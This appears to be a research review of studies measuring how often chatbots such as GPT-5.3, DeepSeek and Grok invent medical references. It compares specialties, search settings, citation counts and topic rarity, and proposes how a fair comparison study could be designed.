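Open models, whose developers publish their weights (the numbers that training produces), invented references at almost the same rate as closed models. The average was 41.3% for the five open models and 42.3% for the five closed ones. Topaz and colleagues also found no clear divide between open and closed models.

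### Three models in neurocritical care

Among recent clinical studies, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* gives the most detailed comparison of models from different developers. On 10 March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for exactly ten peer-reviewed references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care. They switched search off, used a new session for each topic and told the models not to fabricate. Each model supplied 100 references.

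| Result | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5.3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 8% | 27% | 50% |
| Real but inaccurate | 15% | 42% | 23% |
| Accurate | 77% | 31% | 27% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 had almost the same share of accurate references, but most of GPT-5.3's faulty references still led to a real paper, while most of Grok-4's did not.

Seifi and Seyfi also report relative risks, which are one model's rate divided by another's. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, adjusted because the references came in groups of ten.

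| Comparison | Invented reference | Any error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 against DeepSeek-V3 | 3.38 (1.52–7.49) | 3.00 (1.94–4.63) |
| Grok-4 against DeepSeek-V3 | 6.25 (3.07–12.71) | 3.17 (2.03–4.96) |
| Grok-4 against GPT-5.3 | 1.85 (0.95–3.59) | 1.06 (0.76–1.48) |

The study shows that DeepSeek-V3 did better than the other two models on these topics, but it does not establish which of those two was worse, because the interval comparing them includes 1 and is therefore compatible with no difference. The intervals are also wide, so GPT-5.3's true rate of invention could be about 1.5 times DeepSeek-V3's or more than seven times as high.

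The next table gives the number of invented references in each answer, out of ten.

| Topic | GPT-5.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 | All three, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal brain monitoring | 6 | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Delayed loss of blood supply after a burst aneurysm | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Seizures that persist despite anaesthesia | 4 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Prognosis after cardiac arrest | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
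| High pressure in the skull that resists treatment | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Hyperosmolar therapy for brain swelling | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Targeted temperature management | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reversing anticoagulants in brain haemorrhage | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Large stroke with dangerous swelling | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Blood pressure in brain haemorrhage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Chatbots were 7.5 times as likely to invent a reference on the topic with the highest rate as on the topic with the lowest (interval for the relative risk, 1.87 to 30.0). Much of the gap comes from Grok-4, which produced 9 of the 15 invented references on brain monitoring. The order reversed on pressure in the skull, where GPT-5.3 invented seven references and Grok-4 invented none.

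Each cell is based on a single answer, so a poor result could reflect a hard topic or just chance. Even if the ten references in a cell were independent, a count of 0 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 31%, and a count of 7 with any rate from 35% to 93%. Seifi and Seyfi call the topic results exploratory.

Release date doesn't explain the models' ranking. DeepSeek-V3 first came out in December 2024, although DeepSeek has updated it since, and GPT-5.3 was new in March 2026. Asking only for papers from 2020 onwards probably made the task harder for all three models, since recent papers have had less time to appear in training text.

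### Does one developer's chatbot do better than the others?

DeepSeek did not do as well in other studies. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 invented 43.9% of its references, more than GPT-5.2. Two small clinical studies also found that DeepSeek invented many references.

In December 2025, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues asked three free chatbots 20 questions from patients about rosacea, a skin disease, without web search. They then asked each chatbot for the sources it had used. ChatGPT-5.2 supplied 152 references and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied 103. They report rates of invented references by question, from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek, but give no overall rate for either. The ranges overlap too much to show which of the two did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, and only one of its lists for the other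 six contained an invented reference.

The follow-up question in that study assumed that the chatbot had used external sources. With search off, it had used none, so Claude's usual reply was the accurate one.

*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) concerns hypospadias, a condition in which a boy's urethra opens on the underside of the penis. Many of the chatbots' citations named a guideline but gave too little detail to identify a document. The last column of the table excludes these citations and the entries that reviewers coded as containing no reference.

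| Tool | Citations | Invented | Invented, of specific references |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 0 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 (15%) | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 13 (33%) | 13 of 19 |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 4 (24%) | 4 of 5 |

Gemini invented none of its 40 citations, but 34 of them were vague mentions of guidelines. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, was the only one that gave a reasonable number of specific references and invented none. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to name particular papers in the test by Topaz and colleagues, it invented 50.6% of them.

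The order was different again among the free chatbots that De Caro and colleagues tested in March 2026. The team could not trace 10 of the 71 articles ChatGPT cited, 8 of Perplexity's 27 and 4 of Meta AI's 10 to any real paper, but it traced all 82 of Grok's. Grok came first in this study, although a different version of it, without search, came last in the neurocritical care study. A ranking of developers therefore makes sense only for particular models tested with the same search setting.

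### The models that nobody has counted

The newest model in these counts is Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. Nobody seems to have published a count of invented medical references for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which are among the leading models of December 2026. The gap is longer for Google, whose newest model in the memory-only test by Topaz and colleagues is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from April 2025.

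Publication delays explain part of this. Topaz and colleagues published results in September 2026 based on answers from April and July. The neurocritical care study took five months from the test to publication, the rosacea study about eight months, and the librarians' comparison by Ettien and colleagues two years.

The earlier results are a poor guide to the missing rates. GPT-5.5 came out four months after GPT-5.2 and invented less than half as many references, while Anthropic's rate rose slightly over a similar period, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The newest models may well invent fewer references than GPT-5.5, but they would have to be tested to confirm it.

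### How much of the fall is due to better models?

Medical studies that tested GPT-3.5 in 2023 found fabrication rates of 47% and 69%. By 2026, Bernstein and colleagues had found a rate of 7.13% for ChatGPT-5, and De Caro and colleagues had found a rate of zero for Grok. No experiment has varied the model, search setting, topic and definition of fabrication one at a time, so we can only roughly estimate how much each contributed to the drop.

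The test by Topaz and colleagues shows most clearly how much better models reduce fabrication, because it kept the passages, the checks and the search setting the same. The fabrication rate fell by 47 percentage points, or about three quarters, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have rates similar to GPT-5.5's. These three models are large, and several small models from 2025 and 2026 are no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

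Access to real records explains much of the remaining difference between about 15% and zero. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose references from a set of records they were given. In the first round, at most 1.2% of the citations from any of the 11 models matched none of these records. Topaz and colleagues also tested five of these models.

| Model | Invented from memory | Matched no record shown |
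|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.1% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7% | 0.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | 0.36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2% | 0.09% |

The large differences between models almost disappear once they have records to copy from. Choosing from a supplied list is easier than searching for papers, but AI agents that worked on unsolved biomedical questions in *OpenBioRQ* (2026) also did well, inventing only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7%). The exception was GLM-5.1, which invented about 15% of its identifiers. Most of these were clinical trial registration numbers that it had supplied from "training knowledge".

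Search does not guarantee a low rate. Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, could not verify 15 of 45 references (33.3%) from ChatGPT-5.3 with search enabled. Without search, GPT-5.3 invented 27% of its references in the neurocritical care study. These figures are not directly comparable, because the unverifiable references in Kutluay and Kondil's study include books and guidelines, and all 45 references came from one conversation.

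The topic and the task can change the rate of invented references as much as several generations of models. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-4o mini invented 7.9% of its references about hip fractures, almost the same as their own figure for ChatGPT-5. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 16.7% or 45.3% in Naser's audit, depending on the threshold, and 83.4% in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Web browsing in the hip fracture study may explain some of this spread. The full GPT-4o also varied, from 19.9% in mental health reviews to 35.9% on the biomedical passages. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (2026), a cardiology study, found that ChatGPT-5 invented no references in lists of up to ten, but 17% in longer lists.

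Definitions and checking methods can matter just as much. Lowering Naser's threshold from 80 to 65 removes 78% of the measured improvement between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The lower threshold is probably more accurate. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it judged 71 to be real. In a separate sample that scored below 65, about 10% were judged real. The true improvement is therefore probably closer to 7 points than to 34. *OpenBioRQ* initially treated failed database lookups as missing records, which inflated its count of invented identifiers more than tenfold.

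For the strongest models, better recall and more caution probably explain most of the fall from about 60% to about 15%, and access to real records probably explains most of the further fall to 1% or less. For small models, a rate below 10% is more likely to come from search, an easier question or a looser definition.

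## Do rates differ between medical specialties?

Published fabrication rates vary widely between specialties, and just as widely within orthopaedics, where they range from 7% to 88%. The rates from two orthopaedic studies of the same model, GPT-4o mini, are near opposite ends of that range. A difference between dermatology and intensive care, for example, could therefore come from how each team asked its questions and counted the references.

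### ChatGPT-5 on four orthopaedic guidelines

Bernstein and colleagues did the largest orthopaedic count. They took 70 recommendations from four guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons and rewrote them as questions. Of these, 29 were about rotator cuff injuries, 19 about hip fractures in older adults, 13 about cancer in the thigh bone, and 9 about developmental dysplasia of the hip, in which a child's hip joint forms abnormally. Five medical students agreed on the wording. Each then put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5 from a separate paid account, for a total of 350 answers, and checked the references against PubMed.

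The answers contained 2,736 references. The students classed 195 (7.13%) as fabricated and found 1,350 (49.34%) correct in all seven details they checked. The other 1,191 (43.5%) were real but had at least one detail wrong or missing. Only 28 of the 350 answers (8%) had a reference list with no errors.

| Detail | References with an error | Median errors per answer |
|---|---|---|
| PMID | 37.3% | 3 |
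| Title | 30.7% | 2 |
| Pages | 27.5% | 2 |
| Volume | 25.6% | 2 |
| Journal | 18.9% | 1 |
| Authors | 16.2% | 1 |
| Year | 7.2% | 0 |

The 7.13% figure includes real studies that PubMed does not index, so the share of references to nonexistent papers may be lower. The 49.34% figure is based on a strict standard, which counted a shortened title as an error just as it did a wrong journal. Many of the references that failed would still lead a reader to the right paper.

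Of the answers about the four guidelines, none of the 45 on hip dysplasia had an entirely correct list. If the 28 entirely correct lists had been distributed at random among all 350 answers, the chance that none would be about hip dysplasia is about 2%. This suggests that accuracy may differ between guidelines, but each student asked all the questions from one guideline in a single conversation, so the 45 answers came from only five conversations and may not be independent. Bernstein and colleagues did not test for differences between the guidelines.

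Bernstein and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier study by McCavitt and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o mini about the hip fracture guideline and found that it invented 7.9% of 2,556 references. Bernstein's group warns against reading the two figures as a small improvement from one model to the next, because the prompts, guidelines, accounts and browsing conditions all differed. Even if every reference were independent, a difference of 0.8 points could easily arise by chance.

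### Good and bad references come in clusters

The 28 perfect answers are few, but there are far more of them than we would expect if each reference were right or wrong independently of its neighbours. The typical answer had eight references, and each had a 49.34% chance of being fully correct. The chance that all eight were correct would then be

0.4934⁸ ≈ 0.0035,

or about 0.35%. In 350 answers, that is roughly one perfect list, not 28.

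Some answers had fewer than eight references, and shorter lists are more likely to be entirely correct. The middle half of the answers had between six and nine references, and the shortest had three. But even if every answer in the shortest quarter had only three references, and every other answer was as short as these figures allow, we would expect independent errors to leave only about 12 perfect lists. The errors must therefore cluster, with some answers mostly right and others mostly wrong.

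The invented references were also concentrated in some answers. At least half of the answers had none, but one or more had seven. If each reference had an independent 7.13% chance of being invented, even an answer with 18 references, the most in the study, would have seven or more invented ones only about once in 7,000 times.

Several things could explain this pattern, and the study can't separate them. ChatGPT may have searched the web for some answers but not others. Some questions concern well-known trials with distinctive titles, and Bernstein and colleagues thought the chatbot cited these more reliably than groups of similar papers by overlapping authors. If an answer left out PMIDs, every reference in it failed. Since each student graded only their own answers, a stricter student would have produced a run of worse results.

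For comparisons between specialties, clustering means that a specialty represented by nine questions has been sampled nine times, however many references the answers contain.

### Orthopaedics from 8% to 88%

For *An Assessment of the Accuracy and Consistency of ChatGPT* (2025), Knee, Campbell and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 14 questions about fractures in the middle of the collarbone, three times each, in August 2024. Four questions resembled what patients search for on Google. In the other ten, the researchers posed as a trainee surgeon, described a particular patient and asked whether to operate. They searched Medline, Embase and Scopus for the 128 references the chatbot gave and could not find 113 (88.3%). Of the rest, 14 had errors and one was correct.

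This rate is eleven times the rate in the hip fracture study, although the specialty is the same and the model is nominally the same. The gap is too large to plausibly be chance. Differences in the questions are a more likely explanation, because a guideline recommendation rests on a body of studies that other papers cite together, while a question about a 60-year-old with an open fracture and kidney disease may have no obvious paper to match it. Browsing may also have lowered the rate in the hip fracture study. Knee and colleagues suggest that the type of query matters, contrasting their result with that of Kung and colleagues, who found that 87.9% of ChatGPT's references for orthopaedic examination questions were verifiable.

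Two other orthopaedic studies fall in between, though they measure different things. *Investigating the Accuracy and Consistency of ChatGPT* (2025) found incorrect or fabricated details in 31 of the 47 references (66%) ChatGPT gave on ruptured Achilles tendons, a figure that combines the two kinds of error. Kutluay and Kondil could not verify a third of the 45 references that ChatGPT-5.3, with search enabled, gave on open fractures. Within the same conversation, combined scores for accuracy and relevance ranged from 2 out of 9 for initial trauma assessment to 8 out of 9 for early antibiotics.

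Repetition also inflated the number of fully accurate references. One review article appeared under eight of the fifteen topics and accounted for eight of the eleven fully accurate references. When Kutluay and Kondil counted each source once, the fully accurate share fell from 24.4% to 11.1%. Chatbots could therefore seem more accurate in one specialty than another only because they repeatedly cite a famous review in that field.

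### Skin and eyes

The two dermatology studies, one on rosacea and one on scabies, can be compared more fairly than most. Largely the same team ran both. For each condition, they put 20 patient questions from Quora to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in the same week of December 2025, then asked for sources with the same follow-up request. The same nursing specialist checked the references in both studies.

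The results still differ widely. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* reports that ChatGPT-5.2 gave references for all 20 scabies questions and invented none. On rosacea, the model invented between 18.2% and 50.0% of the references in an answer. The studies' definitions of an invented reference can't explain this difference, because the scabies study used the broader definition and should have found more invented references.

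Web search might explain the gap. The team kept it off for rosacea, but for scabies they describe only default settings, under which ChatGPT may search unprompted. The gap may also be narrower than it looks. In the rosacea paper, Uçar and colleagues describe invented references in "several" of ChatGPT's answers, so the range may cover only those answers. If so, the overall rate could be below 18%.

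The chatbots also ranked differently on rosacea and scabies. On rosacea, Claude had one affected answer, while DeepSeek had rates of up to 58.3%. On scabies, DeepSeek had two affected answers, with rates of 16.7% and 20.0%. The scabies study describes DeepSeek as the worst of the three chatbots, but Claude ranks worst in the study's statistical test, which covers the nine questions for which all three gave references.

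The evidence for eye disease comes from a single prompt. In *AI in conjunctivitis research*, Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4.0 and DeepSeek for a discussion of conjunctivitis with 30 references. ChatGPT supplied 15, two of them fake (13%), and DeepSeek supplied 30, two of them fake (7%). They conclude that DeepSeek is more reliable, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (about 2% to 40% for ChatGPT and 1% to 22% for DeepSeek), even treating the references as independent. Their formula counts inaccurate references as well as fake ones, but the 13% leaves out some real ChatGPT references that had incomplete author lists or wrong volume numbers.

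### Rates from six fields

The table adds three more fields. For ear, nose and throat medicine, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) asked three configurations each of ChatGPT and Gemini for papers on 25 guideline topics, on three consecutive days (*Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*). The row on children's urology comes from *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, and the row on neurocritical care comes from *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. Both papers were discussed in the previous section.

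| Field and topic | Model | Date of answers | Search | Counted as invented | References | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics, four guidelines | ChatGPT-5 | Feb–Mar 2026 | Available | Nonexistent, or not in PubMed | 2,736 | 7.1% |
| Orthopaedics, open fractures | ChatGPT-5.3 | Mar 2026 | Enabled | No PubMed article found, including books and guidelines | 45 | 33.3% |
| Orthopaedics, collarbone | GPT-4o mini | Aug 2024 | Not stated | Not found in three databases | 128 | 88.3% |
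| Dermatology, rosacea | ChatGPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | Off | No publication found | 152 | 18.2–50.0% per answer |
| Dermatology, rosacea | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Off | No publication found | 103 | 10.0–58.3% per answer |
| Dermatology, rosacea | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Dec 2025 | Off | No publication found | 43 | 12.5% in one answer |
| Dermatology, scabies | ChatGPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | Default | Nonexistent, or two of three details wrong | Not stated | 0% |
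| Eye disease, conjunctivitis | ChatGPT 4.0 | Published Aug 2025 | Not stated | Title not found | 15 | 13% |
| Eye disease, conjunctivitis | DeepSeek | Published Aug 2025 | Not stated | Title not found | 30 | 7% |
| Ear, nose and throat | ChatGPT, three configurations | Published Jan 2026 | On in one | Totally false | 1,947 with Gemini | 1–22% |
| Ear, nose and throat | Gemini, three configurations | Published Jan 2026 | On in one | Totally false | 1,947 with ChatGPT | 0–26% |
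| Children's urology, hypospadias | ChatGPT-4o | Apr 2025 | Default | Fabricated | 33 | 15% |
| Children's urology, hypospadias | DeepSeek | Apr 2025 | Default | Fabricated | 39 | 33% |
| Neurocritical care | GPT-5.3 | Mar 2026 | Off | No publication found | 100 | 27% |
| Neurocritical care | DeepSeek-V3 | Mar 2026 | Off | No publication found | 100 | 8% |
| Neurocritical care | Grok-4 | Mar 2026 | Off | No publication found | 100 | 50% |

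We can't rank the specialties from these results. Neurocritical care looks worse than eye disease if we pick Grok-4 and about the same if we pick DeepSeek. The requests also differ as much as the models do. Pastucha and colleagues asked only for bibliographic details of papers on well-known guidelines, Knee and colleagues asked for treatment advice in 150 words, and the dermatology team asked for sources only after the chatbot had answered.

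Other fields have counts that don't fit in the table. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models without search on 100 orthodontics questions and found hallucinations in 89.8% of the 500 responses. This is a share of responses, not of references, and it covers invented treatments and devices as well as citations. In 45 of the questions, the wording deliberately mentioned something that does not exist. The rate also counts any citation that the checking program failed to verify, even if the database request itself had failed. Excluding those failures lowered the rate to 74.2%.

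The definition of a hallucinated reference can affect one specialty's rate more than another's. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (2025), a study of treatment suggestions for cancers with particular mutations, counts a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find it anywhere on the internet, and puts real articles missing from PubMed in a separate class. Bernstein and colleagues would have counted those articles as hallucinated. A PubMed-only rule will raise the measured rate in any field that relies heavily on books, society guidelines or journals in languages other than English, whether or not chatbots invent more references there.

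The 64% that Wagner and Ertl-Wagner found in radiology dates from 2023 or earlier and mostly reflects an old model. Two more recent reports tested GPT-4 in general medicine. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* (2025), the model cited papers to justify its ranking of possible diagnoses, and 40 of 201 citations (20%) did not exist. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* (2025), it answered clinicians' questions through a hospital-style managed chat tool and offered references without being asked. Librarians could not verify 102 of the 162 references (63%).

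Fabrication rates can differ as much within a specialty as between specialties. All three models together fabricated 2 of 30 references on one neurocritical care topic and 15 of 30 on another. GPT-4o's fabrication rate for mental disorders ranged from 6% to 29%, depending on the disorder.

### Two topics under nearly the same protocol

Ettien and colleagues tested the same tools on two topics, keeping most other things the same. In August 2024 their librarians asked for papers on teach-back, in which patients repeat their discharge instructions in their own words. In September they asked about neutropenic diets, which limit microbes in the food of patients with few white blood cells. The shares in the second column come from subtracting the teach-back counts from the totals for both topics.

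| Tool | Teach-back, invented | Neutropenic diet, invented |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82 of 101 (81%) | 43 of 76 (57%) |
| Claude | 28 of 67 (42%) | 9 of 71 (13%) |
| Copilot | 44 of 120 (37%) | 40 of 82 (49%) |
| Gemini | 57 of 104 (55%) | 40 of 49 (82%) |
| Perplexity | 3 of 164 (2%) | 7 of 170 (4%) |

Teach-back was the harder topic for ChatGPT and Claude, and the diet was harder for Copilot and Gemini. This pattern may not be real. Ettien and colleagues found a difference between the two prompts overall (*p* = 0.01) but no clear sign that it varied by tool (*p* = 0.33), and the librarians used a mixture of versions. If the pattern is real, a ranking of topics, and so of specialties, might hold for only one model.

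The prompts also differed slightly, as only the second asked for "real" articles in a standard citation format. Ettien and colleagues say they can't tell whether the topic or the wording caused the difference.

### A study that could compare specialties

A proper comparison would ask the same models questions from several specialties under one protocol, with the questions selected by the same rule in every field. Pastucha and colleagues searched the ear, nose and throat category of Web of Science, a large citation index, for papers with "guideline" in the title and at least 100 citations. Other researchers could apply this selection rule to the categories for cardiology, oncology or paediatrics. They would also need to match the topics on citation count. Otherwise, a difference between specialties might only reflect how well known the chosen papers were.

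A comparison of specialties should test fixed versions of the models, once with search off and once with it on, and record whether each answer used search. Every question should be asked in a new conversation with the same wording, including the number of references requested. Two checkers who don't know which model wrote a reference should search for it in PubMed and other sources, and report invented, inaccurate and accurate references separately. Bernstein and colleagues recommend several of these steps, along with statistical models that account for references that come from the same answer.

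The number of questions matters more than the number of references. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* points between two specialties, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

*n* = 15.7 × *s*²/*d*²

questions in each, where *s* is the standard deviation of the rate from one answer to the next. The neurocritical care results give a rough idea of *s*. It was 24 points for GPT-5.3 and 33 for Grok-4, so detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 90 questions per specialty for the first and about 170 for the second. The four orthopaedic guidelines supplied between 9 and 29 each.

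Asking each question several times would reduce the variation due to chance, but not the variation due to some questions being harder than others. With 90 questions in each of five specialties and ten references per answer, the checkers would have to look up 4,500 references for each model, less than twice as many as the five students checked for ChatGPT-5.

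## Are references on rare and little-cited topics invented more often?

Chatbots probably do invent references more often on rare and little-cited topics, at least when they answer from memory. In the most direct medical test, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression and almost 30% on two less-studied disorders. But that test consists of only six answers, and most of the other evidence comes from outside medicine.

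### Three disorders, six reviews

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues ran the test in June 2025 and reported it in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They chose three mental disorders that differ in how much research and public attention they get. Major depressive disorder gets the most, followed by binge eating disorder and then body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance.

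For each disorder, they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews: a general one on causes, effects on society and treatment, and a specialised one on digital treatments. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. The team entered each prompt in a new session and asked for at least 20 peer-reviewed references, preferably from the last ten years. They searched for all 176 references in Google Scholar, Scopus, PubMed and the library catalogue WorldCat. If they couldn't find a paper there, they looked through the journal issue given in the reference. They do not say whether GPT-4o could search the web.

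| Disorder | Review | References | Invented | Error-free, of the real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | General | 35 | 1 (3%) | 26 of 34 (76%) |
| Depression | Specialised | 33 | 3 (9%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Binge eating | General | 36 | 6 (17%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Binge eating | Specialised | 24 | 11 (46%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Body dysmorphic | General | 31 | 10 (32%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Body dysmorphic | Specialised | 17 | 4 (24%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

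With the two reviews combined, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. The last two rates are nearly the same, even though binge eating disorder has the larger literature.

The two disorders do differ in how often GPT-4o made errors when it cited real papers. For body dysmorphic disorder, only 10 of 34 real references (29%) were free of errors, compared with 60% for binge eating disorder and 64% for depression. (The paper's abstract gives 20 of 34, which contradicts its own table.) Of all the references GPT-4o gave, including the invented ones, 60% were both real and free of errors for depression, 43% for binge eating disorder and 21% for body dysmorphic disorder.

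Narrower questions did not always produce worse references. The specialised review had a much higher rate of invention for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%), but a lower rate for body dysmorphic disorder (24% against 32%), though the latter difference could easily be chance. Far more of the real references in the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder were also error-free, which Linardon and colleagues did not expect and do not explain. GPT-4o gave only 17 references in that review, fewer than they had asked for, so it may have cited only the few papers it could reproduce accurately.

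Earlier tests also disagree about narrow questions. According to Naser's survey, Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 became less reliable as economics topics became more specialised. McGowan and colleagues found the opposite with Google's Bard. It gave ten references on a broad question about schizophrenia, and none were accurate. It gave five on a narrow question about using language software to assess suicidal behaviour, and all five had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors.

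Invented references on an unfamiliar subject can also pass a quick check, because most of the DOIs GPT-4o gave for them led to real but unrelated articles.

The study's main weakness is that it has only one answer for each combination of disorder and review. Linardon and colleagues report a *p* value of 0.001 for the difference between disorders, but their test treats all 176 references as independent. If we treat each review as one observation, there are two per disorder, and differences this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The study also covers only one model, and the three disorders can differ in many ways besides the amount of research on them.

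The neurocritical care study offers some support from another specialty. Seifi and Seyfi point out that the topics with few invented references, such as blood pressure in brain haemorrhage, rest on large and well-known trials. Two of the topics with the most, brain monitoring and seizures that persist despite anaesthesia, lack such trials. Researchers also use several names for the same kinds of brain monitoring, so what a model learns about them may be split between those names. But Seifi and Seyfi thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and they do not apply it to delayed loss of blood supply after a burst aneurysm, which had the second-highest rate. Models also made errors on a well-known topic. Of the three models' 30 references on blood pressure in brain haemorrhage, only 2 were invented, but another 15 contained errors.

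### Why repetition would matter

The usual explanation is that a model can reproduce a reference that appeared many times in its training data but has to invent details for one that appeared rarely. A paper with 2,000 citations appears in about 2,000 reference lists, and often in textbooks and on web pages too, whereas a paper with three citations appears in only three lists.

Outsiders can't count how often a reference appears in a commercial model's training text, so researchers use the paper's citation count as a proxy. The proxy is rough because the training text may leave out paywalled journals, and some citations date from after the model's cutoff.

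### Citation counts in computer science

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described real papers but contained errors, and GPT-4.1 had invented the other 17. Niimi's later *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* analyses the same 100 references in more detail, so it does not independently confirm these results.

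For the references to real papers, a program measured how similar each one was to the correct version, with 1 meaning practically identical. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (*r* = 0.75), roughly as

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations).

Each tenfold increase in citations therefore added about 0.2, whether from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

Niimi also identifies two citation thresholds. At about 90 citations, a fitted curve of accuracy passes the halfway point between the least and most accurate references in the sample. Above roughly 1,000 to 1,250 citations, GPT-4.1 could reproduce references almost word for word. The upper figure comes from the least-cited paper in the group the model reproduced almost perfectly, which had 1,248 citations.

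Near-perfect recall seems to become possible at the upper threshold, but not reliable. At 1,248 citations, the formula above predicts a similarity of only 0.76. Niimi's examples of errors include papers with between 2,613 and 19,612 citations. Of the 100 references, 49 had more than 818 citations, and GPT-4.1 got at most 15 of those entirely right.

Some errors in famous references come from confusion between similar papers. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and both are very highly cited. GPT-4.1 credited them with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which is neither paper's title. ChatGPT-5 made the same kind of mistake by combining the titles of similarly named orthopaedic studies.

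Among the 68 inaccurate references, GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals only from about 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model bases the year on when research on the subject was most active. The prompt may be the cause instead. It specified "recent" papers and included a template with the year 2023, and all four published examples of errors give the year as 2023. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, which had no such template, models got the year right in 95.8% of references to real papers with working identifiers.

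These findings all concern errors in references to real papers. Citation counts are harder to use for studying invention, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations. Niimi split all 100 references at the median citation count and found that the more-cited half had higher accuracy scores. But that required giving the 17 invented references a citation count too, and the average scores of the two halves are possible only if at least 14 of the 17 were in the less-cited half. If Niimi counted them as having zero citations, the comparison would have produced much of this difference regardless of what the model had learned.

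A better test would start from real papers with known citation counts and ask models to supply them. Topaz and colleagues used a similar design, but only 19 of their 69 passages had originally cited a real paper, and they report no results by citation count. No study seems to have published a curve like Niimi's for medical papers. Until one does, the thresholds of 90 and 1,250 shouldn't be applied to medicine, because they come from one model and a field with different citation habits.

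### Topic size and model size

The largest study of rare topics is *Predictable Confabulations*, by Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), which tested 38 models on 24 topics. The topics came in groups of four, from broad to narrow. The health group, for example, ran from "health", with 8.5 million publications in the index OpenAlex, to insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria, with 1,331. Each model listed ten references on each topic. Programs scored the references from 0 to 1 by multiplying a score for how well the details matched a real publication by a score for relevance to the topic.

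Quality was higher on topics with more publications for 37 of the 38 models, though for some only slightly. The strongest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed almost no overall trend because it did well on most topics, but it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications.

Smith and colleagues explain this with an idea from research on how models store information. A model has to store more facts than it has room to keep apart, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. The model can recall a fact only if repetition has made it strong enough to stand out from the interference, which is weaker in larger models. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

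quality = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = 1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19.

*P* is the model's number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) in billions, and *S* is the number of publications on the topic. The table shows the quality the formula predicts for models of three sizes on the four health topics and on an imaginary rare disease with 100 publications.

| Topic | Publications | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
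|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8,504,910 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Infectious disease | 469,401 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
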